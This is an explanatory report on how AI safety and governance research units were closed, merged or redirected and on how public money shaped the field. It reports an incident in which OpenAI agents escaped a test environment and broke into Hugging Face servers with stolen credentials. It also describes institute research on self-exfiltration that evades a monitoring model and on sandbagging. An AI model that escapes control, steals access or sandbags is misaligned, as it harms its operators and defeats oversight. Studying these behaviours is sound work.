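FHI's largest team, the Governance of AI Program, had left three years before the closure. Allan Dafoe had started it there in 2017, and in 2021 it became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI, to escape the Faculty's restrictions. Dafoe went to Google DeepMind. Robert Long, who led FHI's programme on digital minds, later co-founded Eleos AI Research. Toby Ord, the author of *The Precipice*, stayed at Oxford in another centre. Sandberg moved to a research institute in Stockholm, and Bostrom set up a small nonprofit.

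In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) claims that AI companies, governments, nonprofits and academic centres now pursue topics that once struggled at the margins of one philosophy department. This is plainly true of AI safety and AI governance, but less true of macrostrategy. Companies and ministries will pay for work on how to test a model, but few will pay someone to search for considerations that might change everybody's priorities. William MacAskill's group Forethought does some of this work, though for a time it lacked the obvious donor, Good Ventures, because Good Ventures had narrowed its focus. Sandberg says that many of FHI's successors are not much like it.

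FHI also made a habit of developing a neglected subject, attracting people to it and then deliberately handing it over to others. Around 2010 it moved most of its effort away from the ethics of human enhancement, its first major subject, because its researchers had come to think that AI and global catastrophes mattered more. Much of the dispersal would therefore have happened even if FHI had stayed open, but the closure removed the place where the next neglected subject might have started.

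Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI) lasted only 15 months longer than FHI. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how to do the most good, and its staff reportedly had better relations with the university than FHI's did, thanks to their senior leaders. On its closing page, GPI states that it shut at the end of July 2025 but gives no reason. It therefore cannot count as a case of lost funding or of a hostile host.

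GPI had been better than FHI at getting its work into mainstream academia. Its researchers published in leading philosophy journals, and 14 graduates of its economics training programme went on to universities such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT. Some of its work was close to agent foundations. For example, Elliott Thornley used decision theory to study how to design an AI agent that would not resist being switched off. Such papers and placements survive a closure well, although the graduates are free to stop working on GPI's questions.

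### Superalignment's ten months

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who already ran its alignment research and had worked with FHI's researchers in 2016. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports that most of the earlier alignment team joined, and that over the four years OpenAI would give the work 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

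OpenAI could have kept that promise while giving the team a much smaller share of its computing power than the wording suggests. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the promise would have come to 20 units in total, or 5 a year. If the company was using 400 units a year by 2025, the team's 5 units would be 1.25% of that year's total.

The team seems not to have received even that. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never got the promised resources. According to Quartz's summary of the article, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and its allocation never came close to 20%. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not immediately respond. But Leike wrote publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power, which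 makes the main claim hard to dismiss.

The team's best-known result, on "weak-to-strong generalization", came out in December 2023. People who supervise a superhuman AI will be like a weak teacher with a much stronger student, and nobody can test that situation yet. So the researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker, smaller model, roughly as capable as GPT-2, to see whether GPT-4 would copy the smaller model's mistakes or use what it already knew to do better.

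The researchers measured how much of the gap between teacher and student the training recovered. In an invented example, if the teacher scores 60%, GPT-4 trained on correct labels scores 90%, and GPT-4 trained on the teacher's labels scores 80%, the recovered share is (80 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or about 67%. In the experiments, a method that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its confident answers when the teacher disagreed brought it to between the levels of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Simple training on the teacher's labels worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, which is closer to what alignment researchers need. Human mistakes may also be harder for a strong model to recognize than a small model's mistakes.

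The team also studied GPT-4's internal workings and trained a model to find errors in code written by other models. OpenAI published some of this work only after it closed the team. OpenAI also offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers, with money from Eric Schmidt, so some of the research Superalignment funded never depended on the team.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its broader research. OpenAI said this would integrate the work more deeply across the company. Sutskever's position had been awkward since November 2023, when he helped remove chief executive Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever's departure may therefore have had little to do with how OpenAI treated alignment research.

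This was formally a merger, but many of the staff left. Fortune (2024) listed eight more departures by August, including that of John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over the alignment work from Leike. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former member of OpenAI's governance staff, estimated that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term safety of very powerful AI had left. FHI's freeze took four years to empty the institute, but OpenAI's researchers could leave much faster because other companies wanted to hire them.

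### Who carried on with scalable oversight

Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks to lead a team on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and the use of AI to do alignment research, an agenda close to the Superalignment plan. Schulman and several former members of the Superalignment team also went to Anthropic, though Schulman soon left. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $1 billion by September 2024.

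Other groups had been working on the same problem all along. In July 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published a large test of debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers. Judges did better with debate than with a single AI assigned to argue for one answer, which might be wrong. Debate's advantage over judges answering alone was largest when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not.

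Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent this form of debate at OpenAI in 2018, continued to work on oversight at DeepMind, then at Britain's AI safety institute, and now at the nonprofit Resolution, which he leads. OpenAI also kept publishing relevant work. It trained models to write solutions that a weaker model could check, and later studied whether one model could catch another misbehaving by reading its written reasoning.

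Scalable oversight therefore survived the closure of its best-known team with little trouble. This fits Waldinger's finding about German universities, that losing people harms research more than losing buildings, since Anthropic gained most of the expertise that OpenAI lost. But the researchers could move so easily only because another company had models of similar strength. Otherwise, leaving would have meant giving up many of the experiments. The field also lost a leading developer's public commitment to spend a stated share of its computing power on the problem by a stated date, which was harder to move to another company.

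### OpenAI's later units

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Its leader, Miles Brundage, had worked on AI policy at FHI. When he left in October 2024, OpenAI moved the other members to different teams and gave the economic research to its chief economist. Brundage said he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent. He also said that neither the world nor any leading developer was ready for such systems.

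In January 2026 Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Rosie Campbell, another member of AGI Readiness, and Patrick Butlin, a philosopher from GPI, joined Eleos, a small nonprofit. Eleos has taken in people from FHI, GPI and OpenAI. Research on digital minds now has its own organization, although none of those three hosts kept it as a separate unit.

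OpenAI set up Mission Alignment in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. The group had six or seven people, who mostly helped staff and the public understand the company's mission. In February 2026, in what it called a routine reorganization, OpenAI disbanded the group, moved its members to other teams and made Achiam its chief futurist. The group did little of what researchers call alignment, so headlines about OpenAI closing another alignment team were misleading. The change is better evidence of how OpenAI wanted to explain its purpose than of what it studied.

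### Google DeepMind drops a method

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would put less effort into sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network trained to break a model's internal activity into many separate features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers had hoped that each feature would match a recognizable concept. The team had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, and in 2024 it had released more than 400 trained ones for outsiders to use.

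The team then tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, spotting users with harmful intentions. A simple classifier trained on the model's raw internal activity performed almost perfectly, even on kinds of request it had not seen in training. Classifiers limited to a few of the autoencoder's features did distinctly worse on those unfamiliar requests. The team concluded that more basic research on sparse autoencoders was a poor use of its time.

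In December 2025 Neel Nanda's team gave up the goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks and said it would choose problems by how useful they were likely to be for making advanced AI safe. The team still released new autoencoders that month for people who wanted them.

Nobody had closed the team or cut its pay when the researchers changed their minds, and they published the experiments that persuaded them. This counts against Collins's claim that secure schools withstand criticism, although the team changed only its methods and kept its basic belief in looking inside models.

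The employer may also have had some influence. A company benefits more from a classifier that catches dangerous requests than from a complete theory of how a network computes, so a team that judges itself by practical usefulness is easier to keep. There is no sign that managers ordered the change, but a purely academic group might have chosen another test. Anthropic's researchers drew a different conclusion, and in the same week they published detailed maps, built with related methods, of the computations inside one of their models.

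### Meta and Microsoft break up their ethics teams

Meta has reorganized its ethics staff several times. In September 2022 it disbanded Responsible Innovation, about two dozen engineers and ethicists who looked for possible harms in new products. In November 2023 it split up its Responsible AI team, which had worked on problems such as biased training data. Most of the staff moved to the group building generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI and that the change would bring these people closer to the products.

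A company can reasonably argue for moving ethics staff into product teams, because a separate team may find a problem only after engineers have made the important decisions, and may have no power to make them fix it. Someone who works beside the engineers can raise the problem earlier, but reports to a manager with a launch date to meet and probably has less time for research that doesn't concern the next product. In October 2025 Meta cut staff who reviewed its products for privacy and other risks, on the grounds that automated checks could replace much of the manual work.

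Microsoft cut its ethics and society group from about 30 people to seven in 2022, then closed it in March 2023 during large layoffs across the company. It kept a separate office that writes its rules on responsible AI. The ethics and society group had helped designers apply those rules.

These cases concern AI ethics more than alignment, and they probably did less harm to the ideas than to the companies' own practice. AI ethics has its conferences and university posts, so the argument over biased systems never depended on Meta. Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. A year later she opened an independent institute with foundation money.

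### The units side by side

| Unit | What happened | Reason given | Where the leaders went | Did the research continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Closed, April 2024 | Bostrom blamed bureaucracy; Oxford called the decision difficult | Bostrom to a small nonprofit | AI safety and governance grew elsewhere; macrostrategy has no host as large |
| Global Priorities Institute | Closed, July 2025 | None on its closing page | Various universities and nonprofits | Yes, but scattered |
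| OpenAI Superalignment | Merged, May 2024 | To integrate the work across the company | Leike to Anthropic, Sutskever to his own company | Yes, at several hosts |
| OpenAI AGI Readiness | Merged, October 2024 | Brundage wanted more independence | Brundage to a new nonprofit | Partly, inside and outside OpenAI |
| OpenAI Mission Alignment | Merged, February 2026 | Routine reorganization | Achiam to another post at OpenAI | It did little research |
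| Meta Responsible AI | Merged, November 2023 | To move staff closer to products | Mostly to Meta's product teams | Mainly as product work |
| Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind | Redirected, March 2025 | Weak results on practical tasks | Nanda stayed | Yes, with other methods |

The table makes dispersal look easier than it was, because well-known leaders are easy to trace and had the best choice of new jobs. A junior researcher at FHI who could not get a contract extended and took a job in finance would not appear in it. Sandberg says the junior staff have "gone on to great things", but as a fond colleague he is more likely to remember those who succeeded.

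Subjects with several possible hosts did best. Governance and scalable oversight already had other employers when their units broke up. Macrostrategy had few other employers, although it needs neither computers nor large sums of money. For such a subject, the hardest thing to replace may be a group of people in one place with time to talk.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A company can also leave its safety teams in place and remove individual members. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later identified as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026), the company first said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information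 with an outside AI safety organization.

The dispute involves an incident that July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

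Balesni had been working with other companies on promises to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. OpenAI answered on 9 October that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say what information they had mishandled.

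Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the material. The two accounts are partly compatible, since someone could share information for good safety reasons and still break a company's disclosure procedure. OpenAI had faced a similar argument after it fired two researchers connected with Superalignment in April 2024 over alleged leaks. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the FTX Future Fund, said the supposed leak was a planning document he had sent to outside researchers for comments, and that he had also upset the company by warning its board about poor security.

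Korbak and Balesni can probably continue their research elsewhere. In 2025 they led a widely read paper arguing that developers should keep models' written reasoning readable so people can check it for bad intentions. Korbak was then at Britain's AI safety institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, a nonprofit, so the idea didn't begin at OpenAI.

The effect on those who remain may be larger. The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissals has discouraged open disagreement. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) also reports this worry. Nobody outside the company can measure the effect, because an employee who decides not to send a message to an evaluator leaves no record. A clear public account of which rule the three broke would help staff know what they can still safely do.

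### Should safety researchers leave?

The day before OpenAI's public reply, Yoshua Bengio asked researchers at leading AI companies to consider leaving. Bengio (2026) addressed his open letter, published by the news site Transformer, to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He argues that safety work inside the companies is not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. He doesn't believe any company or country is prepared to build advanced AI safely, so he rejects each one's claim that it has to build it first.

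Bengio offers an alternative employer in LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that will not scheme against people. He reports that Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to it, which is more than Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety research in 2025. He writes that LawZero and similar groups lack time and people. His appeal is therefore partly an attempt to recruit, although he has been warning about these dangers since soon after ChatGPT appeared.

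He was not alone, as Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic a month earlier with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that important staff still at the company publicly endorsed the warning, which had not happened after earlier resignations. Coxon described colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and thought the best they could do was make their own part of it as safe as possible.

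Bengio concedes that employees have far more information and resources than the public, and the case for staying starts from this. A researcher who wants to know whether a new model hides its intentions needs access to that model, preferably before its release, and enough computing power to run many experiments. Superalignment's main experiment, for example, needed GPT-4. LawZero has yet to show that it can compete. Critics of its design worry that leading models are improving so fast, and cost so much to match, that a safe alternative will arrive too late to matter.

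Many employees also expect that someone less careful would replace them. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes former colleagues who feel trapped by this thought, since they may take part in enormous harm if they stay. This argument is strongest when only one person resigns. If a large share of a company's safety staff left together, the company could not easily find equally good replacements, and the departures would be news. But without its most worried employees, the company might also face less resistance to its next release, so a mass departure could make things worse inside the company even if it helped outside.

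Superalignment is weak evidence about which effect is larger. Many of its members left, and OpenAI still kept its leading position and continued to hire safety researchers, including Korbak and Balesni. But those who left for Anthropic joined a competitor in the same race, which is not the kind of departure Bengio has in mind.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in August 2026. He thinks politicians will not restrain AI companies while outsiders cannot see the most advanced systems, and that METR can show that independent checks are possible. Evan Hubinger, who managed him at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, has stayed. The two men seem to agree about the danger, so their choices depend more on where each thinks he can be useful.

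METR's work needs people both inside and outside AI companies. Its investigators could study the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI invited them in and employees such as Korbak talked to them. If safety-minded staff all left, or came to fear that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, evaluators would have fewer people inside to tell them where to look.

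## How have government safety institutes changed what gets studied?

Since 2023, government safety institutes have created more than a hundred research posts, mostly for testing AI systems or preventing their misuse. Most of these posts are at Britain's AI Security Institute. The American equivalent is much smaller and has had no stable leadership in 2026. Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025, so comparing their work before and after can show whether the new names changed the research or only how it was described.

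### Britain's institute

In April 2023 the British government promised £100 million for a taskforce on the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The taskforce was also meant to find uses for AI in public services. When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, the institute kept only the safety research and evaluations, and the other work stayed in the technology department, as Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*.

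The institute's chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had argued in the Financial Times that spring for slowing the race to "God-like AI". It hired people from the alignment camps and the AI companies, including Geoffrey Irving, who became chief scientist, and Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team. This fits the prediction that new funding and institutions favour the people who helped to build them.

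In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50–60 by the end of the year. The minister for AI later put the number of technical experts at over a hundred in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Few employers of alignment researchers outside the AI companies are as large.

The American centre has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That implies the British institute has roughly $80 million (£60 million) a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for it in October, about two years of that budget.

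The same announcement included £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber defence projects. The institute received £120 million of the £415 million in new security money, or 29%. Most of the rest will fund defences against particular threats. That work may employ biologists and security engineers, but it offers little to someone who studies whether a model has hidden goals.

### Bias and free speech

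In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government promised that the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. By February 2024 the institute's testing covered misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards, according to techUK (2024), a trade association. The institute had also hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts. The Guardian reported that month that the institute had found racial bias in an AI image generator's pictures.

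Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the AI Safety Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter published by UK Parliament (2025), he wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. His department told UKTN that these subjects had "never been priorities for the Institute" (*AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards*, 2025).

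That claim about bias is hard to reconcile with the launch announcement, which named bias as a subject. The department may have meant that few staff ever worked on it, which is plausible, but the government still dropped a subject it had promised to study. Freedom of speech was not one of the four testing areas, so ruling it out probably changed little. The mention of it may have been meant for Washington, where the new administration was accusing European governments of censorship.

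Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Independent in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the decision risked leaving a whole range of harms unaddressed. Kyle's department answered that it dealt with bias elsewhere, and Parallel Parliament (2025) records him citing its Fairness Innovation Challenge. That competition began in 2023 with up to £400,000 of government money, a tiny sum compared with the budget of the government's safety institute, which was the best-funded public institute in the field and no longer focused on AI ethics.

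### What changed in the agenda

In May 2025, three months after the renaming, the institute published a detailed research agenda. This table compares it with the areas the institute had announced in 2023 and early 2024.

| Before the renaming | In the 2025 agenda |
|---|---|
| Misuse, including cyberattacks and weapons | Cyber misuse and dual-use science, plus a new area on criminal misuse |
| Societal impacts, including bias and misinformation | Human influence and societal resilience; bias is not a listed risk area |
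| Autonomous systems and loss of control | Autonomous systems, with detailed plans for testing control and alignment |
| Safeguards | Safeguards, with more work on improving them |

The clearest addition to the research was criminal misuse. On the day of the renaming, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a team to work on it with the Home Office. The team studies, for example, whether models will help someone commit fraud.

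Loss of control remained a major subject at the AI Security Institute despite its new name. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes a benchmark of 50 tasks that test skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. In one task, the system has to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) while doing a legitimate job and avoiding detection by another model.

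The agenda also includes detailed plans for studying sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. A model might misbehave so rarely that a small test misses it, wait to misbehave until a date when testing should be over, or recognize the test and hide what it can do. The institute planned to look for sandbagging in models' written reasoning and internal activity. Alignment researchers have worried about similar behavior for years, though a security agency could call this work counter-deception.

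The institute also studied risks beyond crime and national security. In 2025 it began work on societal resilience, which covers overreliance on AI, disruption to the labour market and the mass spread of AI-generated content. Some of the earlier concern with misinformation therefore continued under this new heading.

Kyle had said that the work "won't change", which was mostly true of the technical research but not of the work on bias. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* notes a growing emphasis on safeguards, alignment and control. This probably owed more to rapidly improving models than to the new name. But published agendas are imperfect evidence. The institute says it cannot publish all its methods and objectives, and it left out the details of its work on dual-use science, which covers chemical and biological risks. The number of people working in each area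 would be better evidence.

In August 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised a post in a combined Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, though the earlier agenda had covered the two subjects in separate sections. Combining them makes sense, since an AI system that escapes human control would probably need to break into computers, but the change could also make autonomy research look more like ordinary cybersecurity.

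In November, twenty-one months after its renaming, the security institute made the alignment camps' central argument in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. It wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute was highly uncertain about this, but it saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham then repeated the warning to a parliamentary committee.

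Evaluations gained the most jobs from these changes, followed by work on safeguards and on controlling untrustworthy models. Interpretability gained some, mainly where it could help detect deception. Macrostrategy gained almost nothing, and researchers in agent foundations had a better chance of getting a grant from the institute than a job there.

### The American centre

The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test new models before release. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to the presidency.

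In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to the US AI Safety Institute's outside research partners, and had asked them to reduce "ideological bias" instead. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems.

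The last task led to new research. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which included a test of how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives. CAISI was testing for this kind of bias while Britain was dropping bias from its own institute's work.

Much of the centre's technical work resembled that of the old institute, which had also tested models for dangerous skills in biology and hacking. But the centre's purpose changed with its name. It now had to help the United States compete with China and represent American companies' interests abroad, and neither task requires a theory of alignment.

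By 2026 CAISI had more trouble with staff and money than with its agenda. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. ABC News mentions other departures but gives no number.

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026. If each employee costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, the full amount would pay for about 33 people and leave nothing for computing. In June, a House committee voted unanimously for a bill to authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100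 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The bill would only set a ceiling, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Officials can still use unpublished evaluations, but outside researchers cannot check their methods or build on them, so the centre adds less to the evaluations camp than one would expect from its budget. Some of its work still reaches the public through partners. In October the data company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks made in partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

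The centre's changes of name have little to do with what its staff can test. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The House bill would rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

Who controls the centre may matter more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Supporters expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. Both could happen, since the centre has a role in the administration's plans to test frontier models before release. Companies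 would find it harder to ignore an office near the president, but politicians could also direct it more easily.

### What the $96.7 million for evaluations includes

One dataset of funding for the field has no itemized grants for evaluations before 2024 and about $96.7 million by the end of 2025. Most of that total is the founding budgets of entire institutes, so the increase doesn't mean that a new camp suddenly became rich.

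| Source | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | $36.5M | A whole institute |
| Australia | $19.7M | A whole institute |
| United States | $10.0M | A whole institute |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10.0M | Research on the science of evaluations |
| European Union's AI Office | $9.8M | Evaluation work |
| AI Safety Fund, financed mainly by AI companies | $9.2M | Evaluations of biological, cyber and agent risks |
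| Open Philanthropy | $1.5M | A grant |

Governments supplied $76 million of this total, or 79%. The three institutes account for $66.2 million, or 68%, though not all of their work is evaluations. Without the institutes, the total falls to $30.5 million.

In 2024, the Canadian government announced C$50 million over five years for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, or about US$7.3 million a year. Part of the money goes to outside researchers through CIFAR, which had paid for Geoffrey Hinton's neural network meetings twenty years earlier, so the institute supports university research as well as testing. Australia announced its institute in November 2025 and planned to open it in early 2026, so the dataset includes its whole budget even though the institute had not yet done much work.

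The biggest omission from the evaluations total is Britain. The dataset lists the British institute and its Alignment Project at about $159 million together, but counts the original taskforce under fieldbuilding. Moving the full $159 million to evaluations would raise the total to about $256 million. That would overstate evaluations funding, since the Alignment Project pays for other research, but leaving out the largest government evaluator is at least as misleading.

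The zero before 2024 is also wrong as a description of the field. The Alignment Research Center had a paid team testing models in 2022, which later became the separate organization METR. The figure for Open Philanthropy's contribution is much too low, since another reading of its database shows about $19 million for evaluations in 2024 alone. Governments clearly created a large new source of jobs for evaluators, but the dataset doesn't show how large, or whether governments were following a camp whose publications were already growing.

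### Public money for theory

The British institute also began funding alignment theory. Its Alignment Project supports work in subjects such as computational complexity, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography, with grants typically between £50,000 and £1 million. The fund totals £27 million (about $36 million), which is less than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety research in 2025. But few of Coefficient Giving's own calls for proposals have been as open to theorists.

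Complexity theory is relevant to scalable oversight because it studies what a weak judge can verify with help from a stronger party. If a judge can do only short calculations and one expert provides a written argument, the judge can settle only questions whose answers have a short, checkable proof. Irving and colleagues argued in 2018 that a debate between two perfect debaters would in theory let the same judge settle a much larger class of questions, because the judge has to check only the step they still dispute. Much of the remaining theory is about what happens when debaters make mistakes or hide a flaw that neither can find efficiently.

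OpenAI gave the project $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the total. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that outsiders should pursue ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. OpenAI says its money pays for more of the projects reviewers had already approved and does not affect the selection.

That arrangement protects the grantees fairly well. It is more awkward for the institute, which tests OpenAI's models and now also distributes OpenAI's money. OpenAI's share, a fifth of one fund, is probably too small to make the institute's evaluations more lenient, but the institute would be in a harder position if companies paid for most of its grants.

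The researchers who benefit may not be the theorists who lost support when MIRI changed its mission. A complexity theorist with a university post can apply without having read anything about agent foundations. Public money may therefore be creating a second group of alignment theorists, who take their questions from existing academic fields and write papers that a hiring committee can judge. The institute's separate £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project, but Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes it as focused on practical matters such as misuse and protecting critical systems.

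Another British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), made a larger investment in theory. ARIA funds speculative research, and in 2024 it committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, wanted mathematical guarantees for AI systems that control things such as an electricity grid. Experts would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise definition of a dangerous state. An AI system would then propose a plan and a proof that the plan keeps the risk of that state below a set limit. A simpler program would check the proof and block the plan if the proof failed.

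Such a guarantee is only as reliable as the model behind it. A proof about a power grid will not help if an engineer forgot to include a power line in the model. The method also works better for problems with measurable dangers than for AI assistants that give people advice, because nobody has a precise mathematical definition of harmful advice.

In late 2025 ARIA shifted the programme towards mathematical tools that general-purpose AI models could use. These models were improving so quickly that ARIA saw less reason to pay for specialized AI systems. Like Google DeepMind when it moved away from sparse autoencoders, ARIA changed its method while it still had its budget. The shift probably helped the programme's mathematicians and hurt its machine learning researchers.

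### Outside auditors by the end of December

Governments can also create jobs for evaluators without employing them. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline follows a voluntary pact in September, when Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

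If each of the six companies paid for a team of ten auditors, the pact would create 60 posts, more than half the number of technical staff at the British institute. The timing is very good for Miles Brundage's audit institute. METR has the experience but says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so it would have to change that policy or find someone else to cover the cost. An auditor paid by the company it inspects has a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis.

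The timetable makes the choice harder, because minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies must have hired an auditor. If the standards deal mostly with paperwork and lines of responsibility, accountancy firms could do most of the auditing. Evaluators will gain many more jobs if auditors have to test the models themselves, for example to check whether a model is sandbagging.

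## Does money make a camp rise, or follow one that is rising?

The alignment camps with the most grant money have not always grown fastest. A dataset of grants and papers, which one person compiled in 2026, records a steep rise in interpretability papers but hardly any grants for interpretability. It also records tens of millions of dollars in grants for evaluations, nearly all from 2024 and 2025. Neither pattern settles whether money made these camps rise, because the dataset misses most of the salaries behind the papers and a camp that is already succeeding can attract money.

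### Money and papers by subject

The compiler counted papers by searching a large preprint archive for phrases typical of each subject.

| Subject | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Itemized grants, all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 | $1.04M |
| Training from human feedback | 25 | 43 | 275 | 1,010 | 1,777 | None |
| All AI safety | 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 | $764M |

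The bottom row comes from a separate search for safety-specific phrases, so it may miss many of the papers on human feedback.

Interpretability papers multiplied by 9.5 between 2021 and 2025, close to the 10.9 for safety papers as a whole. But interpretability's grant funding was unusually low for its output, at $1.04 million. By the compiler's calculation, it had about 37 times as many papers as would be expected at the field's average number of papers per grant dollar.

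The $1.04 million figure is certainly too low, because Open Philanthropy gave $2.6 million for interpretability research to EleutherAI alone in November 2023. Other grants paid for interpretability without naming it. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to its call for technical research, lists topics such as "finding feature representations" and "interpretability benchmarks" among 21 areas that shared one budget. Someone who sorts grants by subject cannot tell how much of that budget went to interpretability, or how much of a general grant to a group that does several kinds of work.

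Companies paid for the best-known teams, such as the Google DeepMind interpretability team listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*. In about 2023, the top of the range for a researcher at a leading company was $600,000 a year. Two researchers at that rate would have cost more in one year than all the interpretability grants in the dataset.

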